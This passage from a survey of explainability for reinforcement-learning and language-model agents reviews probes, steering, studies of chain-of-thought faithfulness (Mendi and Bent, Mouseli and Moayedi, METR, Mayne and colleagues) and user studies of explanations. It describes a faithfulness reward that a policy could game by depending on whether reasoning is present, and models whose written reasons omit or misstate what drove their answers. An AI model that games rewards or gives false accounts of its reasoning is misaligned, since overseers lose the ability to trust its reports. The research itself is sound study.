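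Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues had more success with a second direction, learned from how the activations change when the values of the actions differ. When they used the probe to decide when to intervene and then pushed the activations in the second direction, one model's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. So an explanation like "it went left because it rated left highest" can be false even if a probe finds that rating in the network.

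A probe may also do some of the computation itself. Luo and colleagues partly address this by showing that their maze probe still ranked moves correctly where an obstacle made straight-line distance misleading. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* guards against it by using a decoder that outputs all the steps of a plan at once. A decoder that took its own earlier steps as input might continue them sensibly even if the activations contained only a vague plan.

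### What a working intervention leaves open

The Sokoban network is a favourable case because its layout matches the board square by square, which makes its channels easy to read. Even so, 21 of its 96 channels remain unlabelled. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another type of network and another game. An account of channels and weights is also of little use to a floor supervisor until someone translates it, and the translation must be checked separately.

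A successful intervention also doesn't show what the altered activation represents. One example is the car that ignores the arrows on road signs and steers by the distance. On its usual route, "right" always appears on the same sign as "10 miles", so a probe trained there to detect "right" would work perfectly by picking up the activation for "10 miles". Altering that activation would change the car's turn, and the engineer would wrongly report that the arrow controls the steering. To find the correct label, the engineer has to show the car a sign that reads "right, 2 miles" and check whether the activation depends on the arrow or the distance.

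## Judging reasons that a language model writes for its own actions

A language model can write reasons in plain English before it acts, which seems to remove the need to translate its internal mechanisms for a floor supervisor.

A language model is a policy, like the one that controls the can-collecting robot. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Hista and Numca* (2026) treats this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The only reward comes when the text ends. *CPGD* (2025) also describes a coarser version, in which the whole response is one action and the run ends after a single step. In both versions, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward.

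When a language model controls something else, such as a car, researchers call the text it writes on the way to an action its chain of thought. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, split such a policy into two parts:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $z$ the text and $a$ the action. The first part is the probability of writing this text, and the second is the probability of the action given the text. The observation appears in both parts, so the action can depend on something in the observation that the text leaves out.

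People understandably take the text for an explanation, since it comes before the action, is written in their own language, and doesn't require training a surrogate. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

Ordinary training does little to make a model's written reasons true, though, because the reward depends on how the action turns out. Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned paths closer to an expert driver's even where its written reasoning was no better or was worse.

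### Three tests for one sentence

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and its input includes a note from the building manager asking robots to keep out of the main corridor. Six people are in that corridor. The model writes "The main corridor is crowded, so I will take the service corridor", and the robot goes that way.

| Question | Test | Result that counts against the sentence |
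|---|---|---|
| Does the text influence the action? | Keep the input, but replace the sentence with one in favour of the main corridor | The robot still takes the service corridor |
| Does the text name the factors that influenced the action? | Remove the manager's note and run the model again | The robot now takes the main corridor |
| Does the text let an observer predict other actions? | Ask observers, with and without the sentence, what the robot will do when there are three or nine people | The sentence doesn't improve their predictions |

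A written reason can pass one test and fail another. The manager's note might lead the model to write about crowding, and that sentence might then steer the robot, so the text influences the action but omits what prompted it. Or the model might choose the route directly from the headcount and write an accurate comment that has no effect on the action. Even an accurate reason such as "crowded" does little to help people predict the robot's actions if they don't know how many people count as a crowd.

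*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that everything in the prompt that bears on the answer reach it through the text. The idle comment fails this standard, but the unmentioned note may meet it, because the note's whole effect could pass through a sentence about crowding. Checking only that the text agrees with the action is a much weaker test. Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy can write perfectly consistent reasons while computing the action in another way.

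### An assistant that must know when to stay silent

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried to train a policy to depend on its own reasons. Their assistant follows a group conversation and must choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It might be right to speak, for example, when someone has stated a wrong fact or used an undefined term. The data contain about 173,000 of these points from some 16,000 synthetic conversations, and speaking is right at about 13% of the points.

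They used Qwen3-8B, a language model that can either write out its reasoning before answering or answer directly. The table shows results on 400 test cases. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for speaking and one for silence.

| Policy | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have been silent | Missed a chance to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
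| Original model, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained to give only the decision | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy reward | 0.520 | 32.9% | 39.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, faithfulness reward | 0.549 | 25.4% | 47.4% |

The best policy writes no reasons, and its score falls to 0.367 when it has to write them. Mendi and Bent describe this as a tradeoff between capability and auditability. But the differences between the reasoning policies are small, and the published rates correspond to only 38 cases in which speaking was right. An assistant that never spoke would score about 0.475.

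The faithfulness reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep})$$

where dep is 1 if the decision after the model's full reasoning differs from the decision after only part of it, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 points if cutting the reasoning short would change it and 1 point if not. A wrong decision earns nothing.

The training method, GRPO, samples eight responses to each conversation and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If all eight wrongly stay silent, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing. At first, about 15 of every 16 groups had no variation in reward. Mendi and Bent reduced this to about 3 in 16 with larger groups and more varied sampling, but the scores did not improve.

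### What the held-out checks found

Mendi and Bent kept several checks out of the reward so that the policy could not learn to pass them directly. None showed a clear benefit from the faithfulness reward.

Decision quality barely changed. The 0.549 in the table comes from a version of the reward that compared full reasoning with empty reasoning. The version used for the other checks, which cut the reasoning off partway, scored 0.500.

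Probes were used to test when the decision becomes readable in the network's activations. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "speak" case above a random "silent" one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the original model, the score was 0.66 before the reasoning began, close to the 0.63 that a simple classifier got from the input text alone. The score stayed near that level for three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. Neither reward changed this pattern. For the policy trained to give only the decision, the score was 0.997 before it wrote any text.

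This suggests that the reasoning model does not simply justify a decision it has already made. But a probe at the end of the text may be detecting a conclusion that the text has just stated. Mendi and Bent give this warning about their probes for the reasons behind a decision, and it also applies to probes for the decision itself.

They also checked whether the text gave the right kind of reason for speaking, such as a factual error. Agreement with the correct label rose from 37.8% for the original model to 42.5% with the accuracy reward and 47.4% with the faithfulness reward. This increase is uncertain evidence of progress because two people who labelled 120 of the texts agreed on only 38.3% of them. A correct reason also may not be the one that influenced the policy.

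### Depending on text without depending on its content

The last check measured what the reward was meant to increase. When Mendi and Bent cut the original model's reasoning in half, 27.7% of its decisions changed, which seems to show that the content matters. But when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Without usable reasoning, the model falls back on speaking almost every time, so any damage to the text can turn silence into speech. They therefore measure dependence on content by the difference:

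$$D = \Pr[\text{filler changes the decision}] - \Pr[\text{cutting changes the decision}] = 0.403 - 0.277 = 0.126$$

The reward had no such control. Suppose the assistant writes three irrelevant sentences and then correctly stays silent. If cutting those sentences short makes it speak, it earns the full 1.3 points. The assistant can therefore raise its reward by making its decisions depend on whether reasoning is present, whatever that reasoning contains. Since nearly all the changes went from silence to speech, the bonus would also go mainly to correct silences.

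Mendi and Bent trained three policies with each reward. The values of $D$ were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the faithfulness reward. The average is higher with the faithfulness reward, but the accuracy runs differ from each other by far more than the two averages do. All six values are below the original model's. With one run per reward, they could have reported a large gain or a loss, depending on which runs they got.

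Anyone who rewards or measures dependence on reasoning should therefore include a filler control, although it has two weaknesses. The decision became readable only near the end of the reasoning, so a test that keeps the first half may miss the content that matters most. Filler is also unlike anything the model normally writes, so fluent reasoning about a different case is a stricter control.

### Swapping one set of reasons for another

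*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) used both controls. Its agent moves files to an archive and must leave locked files alone. Occasionally, a message reports that a file's lock has switched, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent must work that out from earlier messages. The table shows what Qwen3-8B did at 400 saved decision points with different text inserted before its command.

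| Text before the command | Attempts to move or delete a file | Attempts on a locked file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21 |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 58 | 27 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 28 | 23 |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 101 | 32 |
| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 |

The content of the text clearly matters here, since neither dots nor irrelevant reasoning made the attempts safer. Even a correct table helped much less than the model's own text.

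They then made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. When the file was locked, the model never moved it with the original reasoning, but moved it in 43 pairs with the reasoning written for the unlocked version. That is almost as often as it moved the file when it really was unlocked (45 pairs). When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history made a difference in at most two pairs.

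The text passes the first test easily, but the sentences that look like reasons may not be the ones that determine the action. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. They conclude that the action follows the plan and conclusions in the text. A swapped text that ends with a plan to move the file is close to an instruction, so seeing the model follow it tells us little about why the model formed that plan. The effect also varied between models, and swapping the reasoning made little difference to the newer Qwen3.5-9B in a version where the lock had switched once.

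### Why imperfect reasons can still inform

A model's written reasoning may omit a cause of its answer and still contain enough to reveal it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers gave models clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten earlier attempts, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out.

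In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. The models did not reliably report using a clue, but another model, reading the text, detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

These results are more reassuring for someone monitoring a model than for someone who wants an explanation. METR gives an invented example in which a model writes that it saw part of a calculation in a dream, then works through the arithmetic in the clue. A monitor could spot that something is wrong, but the stated reason is false. Models also left out simple clues much more often than complicated ones. The manager's note takes no working out, so a model would be likely to omit it. METR's prompts pushed models to use the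 clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested prediction. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for explanations of their answers. Five predictor models then guessed how each model would answer a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

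$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it provides a third of the possible improvement. The results ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

Most of this benefit does not require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the improvement was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller. Most of the improvement seems to come from having a plausible explanation of the answer, and a little more comes from having the model's own.

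Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Each case involved a single judgment, so the results may not apply to long sequences of actions.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also used prediction as a reward. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When the change was a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the ability to detect the cue's influence rose by 35 points, but prediction improved by only 2 points for more general changes. Some of the training texts had been rewritten to state the cue's influence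 openly, so much of the 35-point gain may come from learning to mention such cues.

A written reason is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test on the policy itself. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs such tests by editing prompts. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The program tested whether the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model, and renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. The paper also reports many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from a visible chain of thought, so the edits should include factors that the text never mentions. For the delivery robot, the tests could empty the corridor in some runs and remove the manager's note in others.

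## Testing whether people understand the policy better

A printout of every weight in the delivery robot's network would describe its policy accurately, but a supervisor couldn't use it to predict what the robot will do tomorrow. The printout counts as an explanation only if the definition doesn't require understanding. Whether the definition should require it depends partly on how well people can measure understanding.

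In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) distinguish objective measures, such as whether people correctly predict an agent's behavior, from subjective ones, such as how well people think they understand the agent. They argue that subjective ratings show what users think of an explanation, not whether it serves its purpose.

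### Predicting what the agent will do

Researchers often ask people to predict the agent's next action, as Madumal and colleagues did with *StarCraft II*. The predictions are easy to mark because researchers only have to run the policy to get the correct answers. But Gyevnar and Towers warn that people may guess the answer, and that single actions reveal little about a task with hundreds of steps. Explanations that state the next action also can't be tested this way.

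People can score well by guessing or by believing a false explanation. At a 60% charge, the delivery robot takes the service corridor for 15 of the 21 headcounts from 0 to 20, so a supervisor who always answers "service" is right 71% of the time. A supervisor who is wrongly told that the robot switches to that corridor at eight people, when it actually switches at six, is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need a group that gets no explanation, which Gyevnar and Towers recommend, and a separate check that the explanation is true. They also need to score people's answers against the policy itself, whereas Qian and Zhao used a surrogate.

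In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil a policy into a decision tree and have a language model put the path through the tree for one decision into ordinary language. Participants predicted the agent's actions more accurately with these explanations, but laypeople still struggled to spot facts that a language model had invented.

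Asking people to identify an agent's goal tests whether they understand its longer-term behavior. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 100 people tried to identify which of four goals agents playing *Ms. Pac-Man* had: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Everyone used four types of explanation, in random order. Each game screen appeared equally often with each goal, so people could not infer the goal from the screen alone, and guessing would score 25%.

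| Explanation | Correct goal | Correct when "very confident" | Rated help in understanding the goal (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which was the only agent with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

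This ranking applies only to questions about goals. The description of the next action would be very hard to beat if people were asked to predict the next action instead. The video may also have helped because it showed the agent pursuing its goal, which people can recognize without understanding how the agent chooses its actions. Towers, the study's lead author, had developed the two most successful methods, so a replication by another group would be useful.

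### Spotting faults

A person may predict an agent's actions correctly and still miss a fault in its estimates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested people who saw saliency maps, bars showing the expected reward of each type, both, or neither. How well they predicted the agent's next move varied markedly with the situation. One fault was that the agent's value estimates allowed for attacks on friendly units, which its final policy appeared to avoid. The estimates came from a training method that also learns from exploratory moves. Only eight participants pointed out this fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

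Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 practitioners for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* to find out what developers need. The practitioners often use explanation tools and work in fields such as recommender systems, wind farms and autonomous driving. They wanted to detect abnormal decisions, find the limits of their algorithms and help end users trust an agent appropriately. One described a car that kept crashing at roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the car mistook roundabouts for intersections and couldn't find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts.

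Wu and colleagues grouped the complaints under four names. One is "simplism", where a surrogate repeats what the agent did without giving its reasons. Another is "parochialism", where a tool fails in new situations. A third is "subjectivism", where an explanation attributes reasoning to the agent that it probably can't do. This happened with tools trained on explanations written by people. One such tool reported that a car sped up because a traffic light was about to turn green, but the practitioner suspected that the car was going downhill.

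"Formalism" means that abstract or mathematical output overloads the user. One practitioner had to teach end users how saliency maps work every time, and even people who knew the maps couldn't see how the highlighted parts led to the decision. Another warned that users without the patience or background to follow an explanation tend to rely on it too much. If so, an explanation that people don't understand can do harm, because it may lead them to trust the agent more.

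Wu and colleagues built LangXRL, which hides objects from the agent's observation, measures how much the action probabilities change, and fills in a sentence such as "I observed a pedestrian, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." The part after "to" is based on whatever the action affected most, so the explanation can present a side effect as the agent's aim.

A study tested LangXRL with seven developers and seven end users. The researchers overrode 10 of the agents' decisions in a driving task, and the developers found 87.1% of these changes with LangXRL, compared with 66.2% with a tool trained on human-written explanations. LangXRL's interactive display may account for some of the difference, since the other tool produced only plain text. The changes also weren't faults in the policy itself. Finding them shows that people notice when an action conflicts with its explanation, but an explanation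 of a real fault may make the fault look reasonable.

All 14 participants then drove one of the cars themselves. They reached their destination in 90.3% of runs after using LangXRL and 68.4% after using the other tool. (The abstract gives the improvement as 25.1%, which is neither the difference between these figures nor the relative increase.) LangXRL did slightly worse on formalism, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 for being easy to understand, compared with 5 for the other tool. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the extra information on the screen.

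### Choosing the better of two agents

People who train or buy agents often have to decide which of two is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people, who corrected an agent's moves in a grid world with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed whichever of several trained policies best matched the corrections. The proposed policy could be better or worse than the old one.

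Some participants watched both policies on the board they had just corrected, and others watched them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, the group that saw the largest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the familiar board. The groups' average satisfaction was almost the same, at 4.90 and 4.98 out of 7. People who saw the familiar board gave higher ratings for how well they could see what their feedback had changed in the agent. They were probably right, but they couldn't tell from one board whether the agent had improved on others.

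The test statistic for the main comparison is too large to come from one observation per person, so the analysis must have counted repeated choices separately. Because choices by the same person tend to be alike, the result is less certain than the published p-values indicate. The method also needs the reward function to find the most revealing board. A system with access to that function could instead report each policy's average score, which would help people choose correctly without teaching them anything about how either policy behaves.

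### Why satisfaction can mislead

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people can tell a real explanation from an empty one. The task was to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension, and involved no reinforcement learning agent. An empty explanation might be that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The real one was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

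The 189 participants were split equally into groups that received real explanations, empty explanations or none. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years for the group given real explanations, 3.05 for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none. Real explanations did significantly better than empty ones, but their advantage over no explanation was not significant on this measure (p = 0.07). But the two groups that received explanations rated their satisfaction with the agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

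People can be more satisfied with an explanation without predicting any better, because they are partly rating other things. They may like an explanation because it is clear and seems relevant, even if it contains nothing new. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* study, the sentence about the next action was easy to follow, and people may have mistaken that ease for knowledge of the agent's goal. Ratings may also reflect how well people did at the task. In the pension study, people who made smaller errors rated the practice session and the power of the explanations more highly. People also may not notice gaps in their knowledge until they have to use it. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test.

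Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. In the trial by Singh and colleagues, the images that helped people identify why an agent had failed also made them more satisfied. But in one of the three scenarios, only 27% of the people who saw the images found the cause, compared with 3% of those who didn't see them. Performance can also improve without higher ratings. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), people identified agents' preferences better from separate Q values for each type of reward than from video summaries, but their subjective ratings were no higher.

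More trust is also not always better, because a good explanation of a bad agent should reduce it. Solomon and colleagues therefore asked participants at the end whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. The group that saw the largest differences was the only one in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who chose to play themselves.

### Teaching a policy through mistakes

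Examples of mistakes might help people who find a policy hard to learn from examples of correct behaviour. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrowed this idea from mathematics lessons in which pupils correct a wrong solution and explain the error.

In the study, 39 people learned the policies of two robots in grid worlds. One was a taxi that delivered a package and lost points for driving through mud, and the other could save energy by riding a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, followed by practice questions with feedback:

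- The control group (14 people) predicted the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group (13) predicted the route and explained their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group (12) saw a wrong route, explained the error, then gave the right route and explained it.

The wrong routes came from common mistakes in an earlier study, such as people cutting through mud because they underestimated its penalty. All participants took a test immediately, and 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test. Narayan counted optimal routes and also measured regret, the reward of the best route minus that of the participant's route. Regret gives partial credit to someone who has learned most of the trade-offs.

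The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in optimal routes, regret, rated understanding or mental effort. Between the two tests, the average number of optimal routes rose in both experimental groups and fell in the control group, which Narayan presents in the abstract as a sign of better retention. But the differences were not significant (p = 0.59 for optimal routes and 0.23 for regret), and five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40, so this experiment was too small to show whether the method works.

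The written answers showed how people reasoned. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly wrote about costs and rewards, and they generally did better than those who copied the demonstrations. However, participants chose how to reason, so stronger learners may prefer to think about costs and rewards.

Both robots behaved optimally, so a participant who worked out the rewards could find the right route without knowing anything else about the policy. Someone who predicted the delivery robot's route this way would sometimes be wrong, because that robot doesn't always take the route that earns more points.

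### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

User studies usually assume that whoever provides the explanation wants people to understand. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, emphasise the gap between those who generate explanations and those who receive them. An explanation can help people cooperate, but it can also be used to deceive them. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan on the basis of illegally obtained information, then gives a reason that fits everything the customer knows. The customer understands the reason but never learns of the grounds for going to court.

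To make such deception harder, Krajna and colleagues propose three pillars for truthful explanations. The first is proactivity, which means describing likely consequences as well as the immediate trigger. "A pedestrian appeared" is enough to explain why a car stopped, because everyone can imagine what would have happened otherwise, but in an unfamiliar setting people can't work out the consequences themselves.

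The second pillar is attention to attitudes towards risk. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes, while another takes 5 minutes four times out of five and 30 minutes otherwise. Both average 10 minutes, but a passenger with a train to catch needs to know that the second route sometimes takes 30.

The third pillar, epistemological constraints, requires an explanation to reflect the information the agent had and what it could compute. An explanation of the delivery robot's choice should therefore cite its network's mistaken estimates of each route's value, not the true values.

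These requirements for content are sensible, but Krajna and colleagues don't test them on people. They illustrate the requirements with six versions of a shortest-path problem, suggesting, for example, maps of simulated routes and the distribution of journey lengths. All six versions assume an algorithm that finds the exact solution, so they barely illustrate the third pillar, which matters most for trained networks. A dishonest explainer could also invent harmless consequences, as they acknowledge, so someone independent would still need access to the policy.

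### Part of the definition or a separate test?

Gyevnar and Towers regard explainability as "fundamentally for humans". Krajna and colleagues cite a definition by Halpern and Pearl that supports this view by making an explanation relative to what a person already knows. Suppose a man who lives near a waste incinerator has lung disease. Explaining his illness to someone who knows where he lives means describing what the incinerator's particles do to lungs, but a person who already knows that needs to be told where he lives. By this standard, the printout of the delivery robot's weights explains nothing to the supervisor, although an engineer with the right tools might learn something from it.

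*XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, instead measures fidelity and stability without involving people. It warns that relying too much on human evaluation may reward persuasiveness. The pension study supports this warning for ratings. Prediction tests are harder to pass by persuasion alone, but the supervisor who wrongly believed that the robot switches at eight people still scored 90%.

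Including understanding in the definition has the advantage of requiring people to say who an explanation is for. The drawback is that a failed user study doesn't show whether the explanation was false or merely unclear. Testing accuracy and understanding separately can show which it was. For the delivery robot, an engineer can compare the explanation with the policy at all 21 headcounts, then compare the supervisors' predictions with both. If the explanation always matches the policy but the supervisors' predictions don't, the wording needs to be clearer. If their predictions always match the explanation but not the policy, the explanation is false.

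Separate tests therefore seem the better choice, provided that the request for an explanation specifies the reader and what they need to do with it. The printout can then count as a true description that fails the supervisor's test. The engineer has to check faithfulness before the user study and again after any change to the wording. For example, if supervisors find "six or more people" hard to remember, someone may change it to "when the corridor is busy", which is easier to remember but no longer specifies when the robot switches.
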